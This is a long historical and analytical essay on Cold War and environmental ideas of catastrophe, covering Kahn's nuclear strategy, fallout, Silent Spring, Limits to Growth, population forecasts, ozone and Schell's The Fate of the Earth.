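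Making the crash worse gives each driver a stronger reason to swerve. But it also makes bluffing more attractive, because each knows that the other has a stronger reason to swerve too. People who agreed that nuclear war meant the end of everything could therefore disagree completely about policy. Faced with the outcome in the bottom right cell, disarmers wanted both sides to give up their weapons, while believers in massive retaliation expected the other side to back down.

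Russell thought the game of chicken might go well a few times, but sooner or later neither side could bear the humiliation of swerving. This is his better argument, because it doesn't depend on the loss being unlimited. If the chance of war stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in fifty years is about 40%.

In October 1962, after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, the superpowers came close to nuclear war. Both sides made concessions to end the crisis. Nikita Khrushchev removed the missiles, while John F. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

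### Kahn's reply

Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, rejected the assumption that the disarmers shared with the believers in massive retaliation. A thermonuclear war would be an unprecedented catastrophe in some ways, Kahn (1959) argued in *How Many Can Be Saved*, but it would still be a limited one, and preparation could affect where the limits lay. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table of what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states":

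| American dead | Years until the economy recovers |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people, so in the last row roughly one in nine people survive. Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and concluded that in many possible wars most would not.

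Kahn cared about the differences between the rows. A government that treats every row as "the end" has no reason to prefer a war that kills 10 million people to one that kills 80 million, so it won't build shelters or plan how to stop a war that has started. Kahn thought these measures might save 70 million lives.

He also proposed a civil defence programme, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959) reprints from hearings in Congress. He wanted an extra $500 million, including $100 million for radiation meters, $150 million for finding and equipping existing buildings that could protect people from fallout, and just under $200 million for research and planning. He estimated that inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives.

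Kahn also thought that the all-or-nothing view weakened deterrence. A threat of total retaliation might deter a direct attack on the United States, he argued, but it would not deter lesser aggression. If the Soviet Union gradually increased pressure on West Berlin, no president would sacrifice New York to stop it, and Soviet leaders knew that. Kahn wrote that a country relying on mutual destruction had in effect signed a nonaggression treaty with "almost 200,000,000 American hostages to guarantee performance". *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (Wang, 2014) quotes the critic Louis Menand, who compares the problem to a parent threatening to kill a child for scratching the car, when the child would be more likely to believe a threat of being grounded for a week.

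Kahn described a Doomsday Machine, a device that would automatically destroy the world if the Soviet Union crossed a specified line, to show where relying on the biggest possible threat would lead. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter 2010), a collection of extracts, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine could do well on the first five but fails on control, since nobody could stop it once it had started, and a single failure would kill everyone. Kahn expected his readers to reject the machine, although anyone who thinks the largest threat is the best one ought to want it.

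Many critics thought it immoral to make such calculations. Kahn's *In Defense of Thinking* (1962) replied that nobody shows a surgeon pictures of the patient's children during an operation. When people complained about the "icy rationality" of his profession, Kahn was tempted to answer, "Do you feel better with a nice emotional mistake?" He also thought that assuming the worst did practical harm. It led to poor preparations, because they seemed useless, and created pressure either to make excessive concessions or to start a preventive war. He argued that a responsible person "cannot pose the problem so simply" as a choice between sanity and insanity, which people wanted because it would spare them further thought.

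### Were the planners realistic?

Kahn was right, against the all-or-nothing view, that the outcomes differ. But his numbers were weak. He told Congress that his budget figures were "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments". His team had "scarcely scratched the surface" of what recovery would involve, and he conceded that the uncertainties were large enough to put survival in question. In 1979, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment went further, concluding in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (reproduced by Atomic Archive) that whether a genuine recovery would be possible at all seemed to be "beyond calculation". Kahn's table may distinguish between outcomes, but nobody could predict which one a given war would produce.

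Preparing for war could also make it more likely. The journalist Fred Kaplan, also quoted by Wang, reports that Kahn thought good civil defence would make it healthy to go to the nuclear brink now and then. Suppose that shelters cut the deaths in a war from 80 million to 40 million, but that the government, feeling safer, takes risks that raise the chance of war from 5% to 15%. Expected deaths then rise from 4 million to 6 million. Kahn's table covers only what happens after a war starts, so it doesn't show whether his programme would save lives overall.

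Much of the public criticism was less careful. In a *Scientific American* review quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" and asked whether Kahn really existed.

The sociologist C. Wright Mills and the writer Lewis Mumford made a better objection, that the planners were unrealistic. Mills coined the term "crackpot realism" in *The Causes of World War Three* (1958), before Kahn's book appeared. He meant that officials could be hard-headed about each next step, such as a new missile or a firmer threat, without ever asking where the steps together were leading. Mumford thought that strategists were building a "death trap" and treating human beings as "inanimate objects" (van Munster and Sylvest, *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene*, 2021). Anders likewise held that people who were "nothing but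 tacticians" were the ones who deserved to be called unrealistic.

The objection is strongest against the idea of a controlled nuclear war. For a war to stop at 10 million dead, leaders whose cities were burning would have to keep count, stay in touch with the enemy, and choose not to fire their remaining weapons. Kahn replied that planners could allow for irrational behaviour, as an engineer does when designing the safety system of an asylum. But the engineer can study how the inmates behave, whereas nobody had any experience of how a government behaves under nuclear attack.

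Mills and Mumford gave good reasons to distrust Kahn's forecasts, but those reasons do not show that the only choice was between survival and total destruction. If nobody knows how bad a war would be, it might kill everyone or a tenth of the population. That uncertainty is a strong argument for avoiding war, but it does not count against building fallout shelters.

### Why the fear faded

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public fear then fell quickly. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) reports that 64% of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and that the figure had fallen to 16% by 1964.

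The treaty removed the part of the danger that people could notice. Fallout had landed on fishing boats and got into food. After 1963 the three governments tested underground, so people outside the test sites had little to see or measure. The writer Jonathan Schell, quoted by van Munster and Sylvest, later observed that the weapons threatened everything but "physically touched nothing", and so left people free to ignore them.

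Boyer gives other reasons. The treaty and the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis suggested that the superpowers could manage their rivalry. Deterrence had become a technical subject that seemed to be in the hands of experts. From 1965, the Vietnam War occupied many people who might otherwise have campaigned against the bomb.

None of this made nuclear war less harmful. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when it signed the treaty and more than 11,000 by 1970.

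## From fallout to the damaged biosphere, 1962 to 1980

The 1963 test ban made fallout easier to ignore, but by then biologists had spent years following it through soil, grass, milk and bone. They had found that a substance spread thinly over a continent could build up in living bodies. Pesticides behaved in much the same way, and in the 1970s chemists realised that the gas in spray cans might be destroying the ozone layer. These dangers came from farming, housekeeping and industry and grew a little every year.

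### Strontium in milk teeth

Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear fission. It resembles calcium chemically, so plants take it up from the soil, cows pass it into their milk, and children build it into their bones and teeth. It loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called it "the most dreadful poison in the world".

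In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring strontium-90 in milk teeth, which children lose anyway. A citizens' committee in St. Louis, whose founders included the plant physiologist Barry Commoner, started collecting them that December. Volunteers gave out forms in schools, libraries and drugstores, and children who sent in a tooth got a badge. By 1970 the committee had almost 300,000 teeth. *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that strontium-90 levels rose 100-fold among children born between 1945 and 1965, and that they rose and fell with the bomb tests. Mangano's *Incisors in the heartland* (2011) gives a 50-fold rise between children born in 1950 and 1963. The different starting years may explain the gap, since there was almost no strontium-90 to absorb in 1945.

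A physician from the university presented the results to the Senate in support of the test ban. They proved that children had absorbed fallout, but the survey never examined whether it had made them ill. Mangano cites a federal estimate from 2002 that fallout caused about 15,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Nobody could have identified these among the millions of other cancer deaths. The harm was also very different from the "universal death" that Russell had feared, because everyone received a small dose in peacetime, and Americans received much of theirs from their own government's tests.

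### "No enemy action"

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and the best-known science writer in America, applied this lesson to pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962). The book opens with an imaginary town where the birds have vanished, the livestock are dying and children fall ill at play. A few weeks earlier, a white powder had fallen on the roofs like snow. The powder is a pesticide, though readers who remembered the white flakes from the Castle Bravo test might have taken it for fallout. Carson wrote that "no witchcraft, no enemy action" had silenced the town and that the people had done it themselves.

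The environmental historian Linda Lear, in an introduction to Carson's book, says that Carson deliberately used the public's knowledge of fallout as a reference point. Stoll's *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring* says the timing helped, because alarm about fallout was peaking when Carson's book came out. Carson called pesticides the "sinister and little-recognized partners of radiation", since both lie in the soil for years, pass from one organism to another and can damage genes. She named environmental contamination as the central problem of the age "along with the possibility of the extinction of mankind by nuclear war".

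The two dangers in that sentence differ in that a nuclear war might never happen, whereas contamination was already under way. In a later chapter of *Silent Spring*, Carson argues that for most people mass spraying matters less than small exposures repeated daily throughout life. Her examples include treated shelf paper, floor wax and mothproof blankets. Each purchase does little harm, so no one ever decides to poison the population.

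Small doses can become large ones through bioaccumulation. DDT and related pesticides dissolve in fat and break down slowly, so an animal stores them faster than it can get rid of them. A predator eats many such animals and takes in what each of them has stored, so the concentration tends to rise at each step up the food chain. In the 1950s, workers treated Clear Lake in California with DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats that didn't even bite. Buckley, in *Environmental Effects of DDT*, gives the amounts that researchers found:

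| Where | DDD, parts per million |
|---|---|
| Lake water, when treated | 0.02 |
| Plankton | 10 |
| Fat of fish that eat plankton | 903 |
| Fat of fish that eat other fish | 2,690 |
| Fat of grebes, which eat fish | 2,134 |

The last three figures are for fat, where the chemical collects, so they overstate the concentration in the whole animal. The grebes' fat contained about 100,000 times the concentration in the water. Their nesting colonies shrank from more than 1,000 pairs to about 30, according to passages from Carson in *Silent Spring's Chapter 4* (Rachel Carson Landmark Alliance, 2022). Shortly after the last treatment, nobody could find any DDD in the water, so someone who tested only the water would have concluded that the lake was clean.

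The chemicals also travelled. When DDT turned up in a shark's liver in the late 1950s, Buckley recalls, researchers first assumed they had contaminated the sample. After a second sample gave the same result, they considered a natural substance and then a local spill. Eventually they found DDT even in Antarctic penguins. *DDT Residues in an East Coast Estuary* (Woodwell, Wurster and Isaacson, 1967) reported 0.04 parts per million in plankton on Long Island and 75 in a gull. George Woodwell worked at an Atomic Energy Commission laboratory, where he had been exposing a forest to radiation to see which species died first. His career, like Commoner's, supports Zimmer's claim that people and methods moved from fallout research to ecology.

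Carson's case about birds has held up well. A breakdown product of DDT thins the eggshells of eagles, ospreys and pelicans, and these birds began to breed more successfully after the United States cancelled nearly all uses of DDT in 1972. Her case about people was weaker. Buckley, writing in the 1980s, found no clinical or epidemiological evidence that approved uses had harmed anyone, and noted that DDT is credited with saving millions of people from typhus and malaria. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed DDT as probably carcinogenic. Carson asked whether people could spray so much poison without making the earth "unfit for all life", but she never explained how pesticides might kill everyone.

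### A model of the whole world

Carson followed particular chemicals through the environment. In 1968 the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei brought together the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and businessmen who wanted to know how the world's problems affected one another. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed the group a computer model of the world in 1970. A team under Dennis Meadows then built a more detailed version called World3. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used it to study population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution together.

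A model of this kind has stocks, which are amounts of something, and flows, which add to them or take away from them. It also has feedback loops, in which a change in a stock leads to further changes in the same stock. A lake with a fishing fleet has all of these. Suppose the lake can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the fish increase by 10% a year whenever there is room. The fleet catches 60 tonnes in the first year. Its owners spend their profits on more boats, so the catch grows by 20% a year.

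| Year | Catch (tonnes) | Fish left at the end of the year | Growth those fish can add next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 104 | 996 | 100 |
| 6 | 149 | 919 | 92 |
| 8 | 215 | 700 | 70 |
| 10 | 310 | 254 | 25 |
| 11 | 279 | 0 | 0 |

The fish are a stock, and their growth and the catch are flows. One loop drives expansion, because a bigger catch pays for more boats, which make a bigger catch. Another loop ought to stop it, because a shortage of fish makes new boats unprofitable, but it acts after a delay. The owners look at their catch, which passes the sustainable limit in year 4 and keeps rising for six more years. By the end of year 8, it would no longer be enough to stop buying boats, because the fleet is taking 215 tonnes a year and the fish can replace only 70. This is called overshoot, and it has also lowered the sustainable limit.

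World3 was built on the same reasoning but covered the whole planet and had far more equations. In the main scenario, which the team called the standard run, people carry on roughly as before. Industry uses up the best mineral deposits, so it spends more of its output on extracting poorer ones and has less left to replace worn-out machines. Industrial output falls, and farming falls with it because it depends on fertiliser and fuel. Scene on Radio's *At the Tipping Point* (2024) dates the turning point to the first few decades of this century and the sharp fall in population to around 2050. It adds that Donella Meadows, the lead author, later said this did not mean the complete collapse of civilisation.

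When the team doubled the available resources, growth lasted longer before pollution reversed it. Halting population growth in 1975 and industrial growth in 1985 gave a much milder result, although resource shortages eventually reduced output in that run too. The team presented these scenarios as consequences of different assumptions, not as forecasts, but many readers took the standard run as a prediction.

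Economists objected that the model had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less, recycle more and look for substitutes. A group at the University of Sussex found that small but steady yearly improvements in finding resources and controlling pollution could put off the collapse indefinitely. A recent critique, *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), argues that the design of the scenarios ranks ways of life, since every path based on growth, capitalist or socialist, leads to collapse. That description of the results is fair, but the results follow from the assumption that growth reaches limits faster than technology can raise them, and calling the assumption political doesn't settle whether it is true.

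The model is hard to check against what has happened since 1972. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios with real data. The two that fitted best were one with doubled resources, which ends in a steep decline, and one with exceptional technical progress, which ends in a gentle decline. These scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so a good fit up to then cannot show which of them the world is following. The most recent comparison, *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024), adjusted the model's settings to match the data more closely. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed within about a decade, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later than before. But it kept the equations that produce the collapse, so the result shows only that the data are compatible with a collapse. The next ten years should be a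 much better test.

### The famine that did not come

Some forecasts from this period have clearly failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", the date on which a curve they had fitted to past population figures reached infinity. Each doubling on their curve takes half the time left before that date, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. A population that doubled in the 33 years after 1960 would therefore double again in the next 17. They knew that an infinite population was impossible, and the date was partly a joke. The growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and then fell, and in 2025 the world had a little over eight billion people. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) looks back at how the old pattern ended.

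The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) together, although only Paul's name appeared on the cover. They claimed, as Beard and Torres recall, that "hundreds of millions" of people could starve, and the book placed these deaths in the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich also doubted that India could feed itself by 1971, if ever.

Instead, Indian farmers planted new high-yield wheat and used more fertiliser and irrigation. Their wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed a few million people in the 1970s, not hundreds of millions, and war and government policy were major causes. Since 1968, the world's population has more than doubled, food production has grown even faster, and the average number of children per woman has fallen by about half.

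The Ehrlichs' warning probably deserves little credit for preventing the mass death it predicted, because plant breeders had been developing the new wheat in Mexico since the 1940s. The Ehrlichs were right that population could not keep growing at 2% a year, but they wrongly assumed that mass death would stop the growth.

Many population writers also held ugly views about which people were the problem. Beard and Torres describe two influential books of 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, as "dripping with racial prejudice" and with colonial interests in the survival of the West. Vogt wrote that Indians bred "with the irresponsibility of codfish" and counted Chile's high death rate among its national assets. Someone who thought this way would see a vaccination campaign in a poor country as a threat. These views affected what the writers counted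 as a catastrophe and which remedies they would consider.

*The Population Bomb* begins with Ehrlich's taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum. Delhi then had far fewer people than greater Paris, so poverty had shocked him more than the number of people. He also told Americans to have fewer children, because each of them consumed so much. Commoner thought Ehrlich was wrong to blame population. American pollution had grown many times faster than the American population since 1946, and Commoner attributed most of it to new products such as detergents, plastics and pesticides. Meanwhile, fear of overpopulation helped to justify coercion. In one year, between 1976 and 1977, Indian officials sterilised about six million men, many under threat of losing pay or services.

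### The ozone layer in peace and war

From the late 1960s, some scientists began to study the air, oceans, ice and living things as parts of one system. In 1969 Mikhail Budyko in Leningrad and William Sellers in Arizona separately published simple models of how ice affects the climate. Ice reflects sunlight, so a cooler earth with more ice absorbs less heat and cools further. In their models, sunlight only had to weaken by about 2% for ice to cover the planet, while a smaller drop caused only limited cooling. A threshold like this makes past experience a poor guide, because the first 1% of change may do little harm while the next does an enormous amount. Researchers later built the "planetary boundaries" framework on similar reasoning.

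The chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis drew a more comforting conclusion from the same way of thinking. Their Gaia hypothesis held that living things keep the atmosphere suitable for life. They pointed out that the air contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. This mixture is good evidence that life affects the air, but much weaker evidence that life regulates the air for its own benefit.

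Lovelock had also invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of pesticides. On a voyage that began in 1971 he used it to look for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, and found them in the air over the whole length of the Atlantic. He and his colleagues wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases would end up. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

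Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Because the chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged, a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also made them dangerous in the stratosphere, just as DDT's persistence had been both a selling point and a danger. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured an ozone loss that could be attributed to CFCs.

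Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone through a similar cycle, and nuclear explosions produce them. The fireball heats the air until nitrogen and oxygen combine, and a large explosion carries these oxides into the stratosphere. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences published a study of a war in which the two sides exploded 10,000 megatons, about half of their arsenals. The Academy estimated that the northern hemisphere would lose 30 to 70% of its ozone and the southern hemisphere 20 to 40%, with recovery taking years. More ultraviolet light would reach crops, animals and people in countries that had taken no part in the war. These estimates were uncertain. The big Soviet and American tests of 1961 and 1962 should have reduced ozone slightly, but the records showed no clear drop.

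This was the closest anyone came in the 1970s to explaining how damage to living systems could lead to human extinction, and the academy's president, Philip Handler, concluded that humanity would survive. Environmental writers had not explained it either. In the standard run of World3, population falls steeply but does not reach zero, and the hundreds of millions of deaths the Ehrlichs warned of would have been at most a modest fraction of humanity, possibly under a tenth. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, finds many dire warnings in writing about collapse but still no comprehensive scientific assessment of whether ecological breakdown could kill everyone.

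Officials at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had asked for the academy's study, drew a different lesson from it, that a country launching a massive attack might badly damage its own environment even if nobody fired back. The agency's director, Fred Iklé, was also struck that governments had owned hydrogen bombs for about twenty years before scientists noticed, more or less by chance, that the bombs could damage the ozone layer. Nobody could say what else scientists had missed, and Jonathan Schell made that ignorance part of his argument in *The Fate of the Earth* in 1982.

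## Jonathan Schell's The Fate of the Earth, 1982

Scientists learned in 1954 how far fallout could travel because a bomb test was much bigger than planned. They noticed the danger to the ozone layer in the 1970s because some of them were worried about supersonic airliners. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) argued that if experts had missed such large effects for so long, they had probably missed others, so nobody could promise that humanity would survive an all-out nuclear war.

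Schell was a staff writer at the *New Yorker* who had become known for his reporting on the Vietnam War. According to van Munster and Sylvest, he first wrote about nuclear weapons in a book on Richard Nixon's presidency, where he argued that the United States had kept fighting in Vietnam partly to convince the Soviet Union of its resolve. The *New Yorker* published his next book, *The Fate of the Earth*, as three long essays on the physical effects of a nuclear war, the meaning of extinction, and the political system that kept the weapons in place.

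### A republic of insects and grass

In 1982 the world had about 50,000 nuclear warheads, which together had 1.6 million times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Schell complained that politicians who warned of "the end of the world" could mean the ruin of the warring countries, the collapse of civilisation, human extinction or the death of all life. He thought these outcomes probably called for different policies. Kahn, whose views on nuclear war Schell otherwise rejected, had also insisted on distinguishing between outcomes.

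Schell begins with the effects of a single bomb. A one-megaton bomb exploded in the air would flatten most buildings within four and a half miles and burn exposed skin nine and a half miles away. Exploded on the ground, it could spread deadly fallout over more than 1,000 square miles. An attack with thousands of such bombs would destroy the United States or the Soviet Union as a society, and he thought anyone who planned for recovery was dreaming. But he considered it extremely unlikely that explosions and radiation alone would kill everyone on earth. If humanity died out, he thought, it would be because the planet had become unfit to live on.

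Scientists knew of three ways in which a nuclear war could directly damage the whole planet. Worldwide fallout, which Russell had expected to bring "universal death", now looked like the least dangerous. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1975 that a 10,000-megaton war would expose each person in the northern hemisphere to about four rems of radiation over several decades. A lethal dose is a few hundred rems received at once. Cancer deaths would rise by about 2%. Dust in the stratosphere would block some sunlight and, together with smoke, cool the earth's surface by about one degree Fahrenheit. Ozone loss might cool it by another degree. A drop of two degrees could end wheat growing in Canada. Research on nuclear winter would soon suggest a far larger drop.

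Schell worried most about how ozone loss would harm living things. If 70% of the ozone disappeared, the sun would badly burn people in about ten minutes. People could protect their eyes with goggles, but animals could not. Frederick Urbach, a medical researcher who exposed mice to ultraviolet light, told him that the mice's corneas turned opaque and that blind animals do badly in the wild. Blinded insects would stop pollinating plants, and the loss of plants would harm the insects in turn. Single-celled algae feed almost everything else in the ocean. One of these algae escapes strong sunlight by diving, but experiments suggested that with only 16% less ozone, the light would kill it before it got deep enough.

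Carson had followed pesticides through food chains, and Schell applied the same kind of ecology to a war that a few people could start in minutes. His account therefore combines military confrontation with ecological interdependence. He called the nuclear danger "the very center of the ecological crisis" and compared it to Everest, with pollution and other everyday damage as the foothills. Nitrogen oxides attack ozone in the same way whether they come from an airliner or a bomb. Schell mentioned global heating as another danger of this kind, but thought nuclear war was unique because it would leave no time to notice the damage and stop.

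Schell admitted that the chain from blind insects to human extinction had many links that nobody had measured. He argued that this ignorance should make people more worried, because the effects would make one another worse and forecasters would tend to miss the combinations. But some effects would partly cancel out. A thinner ozone layer, for example, would warm the ground by letting in more sunlight but would also cool it in other ways. By Schell's own account, scientists had also lowered their estimates of ozone damage after 1975, then raised them again from about 1977.

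### Extinction as a second death

In the second essay, Schell imagines a world council with the power to do anything necessary to remove the danger. It destroys every nuclear weapon, but governments can build more. It destroys the weapons factories, then the factories that made their equipment, and finally the blueprints. This gains a few decades at most, because anyone who understands modern physics can start again. Fleeing into space wouldn't help either, since the colonists would take the knowledge with them.

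Anders had also said that people could not unlearn how to make the bomb. Schell added a way to measure how much safety was still possible, an imagined companion to the Doomsday Clock that would show how long people could be certain of surviving. Unlike the original, it would measure real time, in hours, months or years. With missiles ready to launch, it would show almost no time. If governments stored the warheads apart from the missiles, it would show how long they needed to remount them, and if they destroyed the warheads, how long they needed to build new ones.

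Schell then asked what extinction would add to the deaths of everyone alive, and compared two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may eventually repopulate the earth. In the other, a chemical makes everyone sterile but does no other harm, so no more children are born and the last people die of old age. Schell called the loss of all future generations a "second death". A nuclear war could kill billions of people and also cause this second death, which he feared people would overlook because the billions of deaths would overwhelm them. The philosopher Derek Parfit published a similar comparison two years later.

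Schell took much of this from Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she described a "common world" of institutions, cities, art and knowledge, which people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. She also wrote about "natality", the human capacity to begin something new, which she traced to the fact that every birth brings a newcomer. She thought that politics depends on this capacity and that totalitarian governments try to destroy it. Schell applied the idea more literally, arguing that extinction would prevent the births themselves, so nobody would be left to begin anything or to inherit the common world.

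Arendt wrote very little about nuclear weapons, although Anders was her first husband and Jaspers a close friend. Van Munster and Sylvest report that in the early 1970s Schell asked her why, and she answered, "You do it! You have it in your bones". Schell thought she was speaking to his whole generation, whose bones contained strontium-90 from the bomb tests.

It is hard to say whom extinction harms, since the dead would not mourn and people who never exist cannot miss anything. Schell replied that the threat of extinction already harms the living, because raising children, making art and founding institutions all lose part of their point if nobody will come afterwards. He conceded that no one could prove the threat had changed how people live. His reply also explains only the harm of the threat, not of extinction itself. If everyone died tomorrow without warning, they would have suffered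 no such loss of meaning, yet Schell would still have thought it the worst thing that could happen.

He also disagreed with Jaspers, who had written that people might have to stake all human life to save a life worth living. Schell answered that a person may give up their own life for others, but that sacrificing everyone would leave nobody to benefit. He also argued that when a government risks everyone's life, a few people are sacrificing all the rest, including future generations, who had no say.

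Schell warned that a government claiming to protect the human race could excuse any crime short of extinction, and he thought this had already begun in the 1970s, when relations between the superpowers improved. Soviet officials accused their critics of wrecking the peace, and Nixon asked Americans to accept his abuses of power as minor compared with peace. Treating extinction as an unlimited loss seems to justify any tyranny that lowers the risk, as it did in Russell's case. Schell ruled this out with a separate moral rule, taken from Socrates and Jesus, that people must not answer evil with evil.

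### Why he blamed sovereignty

Schell began the third essay by arguing that war between two well-armed nuclear powers could no longer settle a dispute. Earlier wars had done so because one side ran out of strength and had to give in, but two such powers would both be destroyed before either ran out of missiles. Yet states still claimed the right to defend their interests by force, which he saw as the core of national sovereignty. He compared the system of sovereign states to a polluting factory, with independence as the product its users want and extinction as a possible by-product.

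Schell found a gap in the logic of deterrence, which was supposed to make this system safe. Once an attack has destroyed a country, retaliation can't protect anyone and might finish off the living systems that the rest of the world depends on. An attacker who understands this has reason to doubt the threat of retaliation. To make such threats believable, Kahn had suggested that leaders commit themselves to an irrational response, and the economist Thomas Schelling had suggested that they leave part of the decision to chance. Nixon's chief of staff recalled that Nixon wanted America's enemies to think he might be mad enough to start a nuclear war.

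Schell admitted that deterrence works better in practice than in theory. Surviving leaders might retaliate out of revenge, and no attacker could safely assume they wouldn't. He objected more strongly that governments also kept the weapons for purposes other than preventing their use. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter promised to defend the Persian Gulf by "any means necessary". The United States could not have stopped a Soviet army there with conventional forces, so Schell took this as a nuclear threat, made largely to protect oil supplies.

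Schell concluded that countries had to give up nuclear and conventional weapons, surrender their sovereignty, and create a peaceful way to settle disputes. He left the design of that system to others. This was a large omission, because an authority able to stop every country from secretly rearming would need great power. Hook's earlier question about how anyone could resist a tyrannical world government applied to Schell's proposal too.

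### Treating a possibility as a certainty

Schell accepted that a nuclear war might not kill everyone, and even that extinction might be unlikely. He still thought that people had to act as though it were certain. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A full-scale nuclear war might cause human extinction.
2. Extinction would end every human purpose and leave no second chance, so it would be worse than any finite loss.
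3. Nobody can find out by experiment how likely it is, because there is only one earth and the experimenters live on it.
4. Even a small chance of an unlimited loss counts as an unlimited loss, so the exact probability makes no moral difference.
5. People must therefore act as if they knew that a nuclear war would cause extinction.

In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye objected to the last two steps of Schell's argument. Van Munster and Sylvest quote Nye as saying that Schell had used "a verbal sleight-of-hand" to reach "a dubious moral judgment of equivalence" between a possible extinction and a certain one.

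A simple example supports Nye. By Schell's arithmetic, a treaty that lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% achieves nothing, yet he supported arms control treaties as temporary help, like an aspirin for a patient who needs surgery. He also accepted that some danger would remain after disarmament, so his arithmetic gives no reason to prefer disarmament either, a problem it shares with Pascal's wager.

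Schell's claim that extinction would be an infinite loss is doubtful. He based it on the argument that people are the source of all value, so no ordinary standard can measure the loss if they went extinct. But a loss that can't be measured isn't necessarily infinite. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that one cannot even call the end of the world bad in any simple sense, which doesn't fit well with calling it infinitely bad.

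The argument works better if the loss from extinction is large but finite. In the table below, a nuclear war short of extinction is assumed to kill 2 billion people. Extinction means the loss of the 4.6 billion people alive in 1982 in the middle column, and of 1,000 billion present and future lives, a figure chosen only for illustration, in the right-hand column.

| Chance that the war causes extinction | Expected loss, counting only the living (billions of lives) | Expected loss, counting future people too (billions of lives) |
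|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 101.8 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 1,000 |

If future people count, a nuclear war certain to cause extinction is more than 80 times as bad as one with a 1% chance of causing it, so Schell was wrong to treat the two as morally the same. But even a 1% chance makes the war six times as bad as it would be with no such risk. If only living people count, that 1% hardly matters. A more modest version of Schell's argument therefore survives. If the second death is a real loss, a small chance of extinction can be the most important thing about a nuclear war.

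The table doesn't show that governments should disarm. Suppose that keeping nuclear weapons carries a 10% chance of war over a century, and that a war would be equally destructive with or without disarmament. The world should disarm if doing so lowers the chance to 5%, but not if it raises the chance to 15%, perhaps because some countries cheat and others panic. A larger loss makes it more important to choose correctly, but it doesn't determine which policy makes war less likely.

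Schell was right that nobody can test the effects of a nuclear war by experiment, because there is only one Earth. Scientists can still narrow the uncertainty by studying smaller disturbances and building models, and he drew on such work himself. But they may never settle the question, and governments that wait for proof run the risk in the meantime. As van Munster and Sylvest read him, the exact odds of extinction mattered less to Schell than the fact that it was possible. He also didn't want scientific uncertainty to become an excuse for doing nothing.

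### A bestseller in the year of the freeze

The book came out when many Americans were already alarmed about nuclear war. In 1981 a Defense Department official, T. K. Jones, had recommended that people survive one by digging holes and covering them with earth. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everyone's going to make it," he told a reporter, according to an essay on Schell in The New Republic. Schell's line that "there is no hole big enough to hide all of nature" was a reply of sorts to this advice.

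According to van Munster and Sylvest, only Jane Fonda's workout book was outselling *The Fate of the Earth* at the time. They credit Schell with bringing specialist research on the ecological effects of nuclear war to ordinary households and giving new energy to the disarmament movement. The Reagan White House coordinated a response to the book, which they take as a sign of its political importance.

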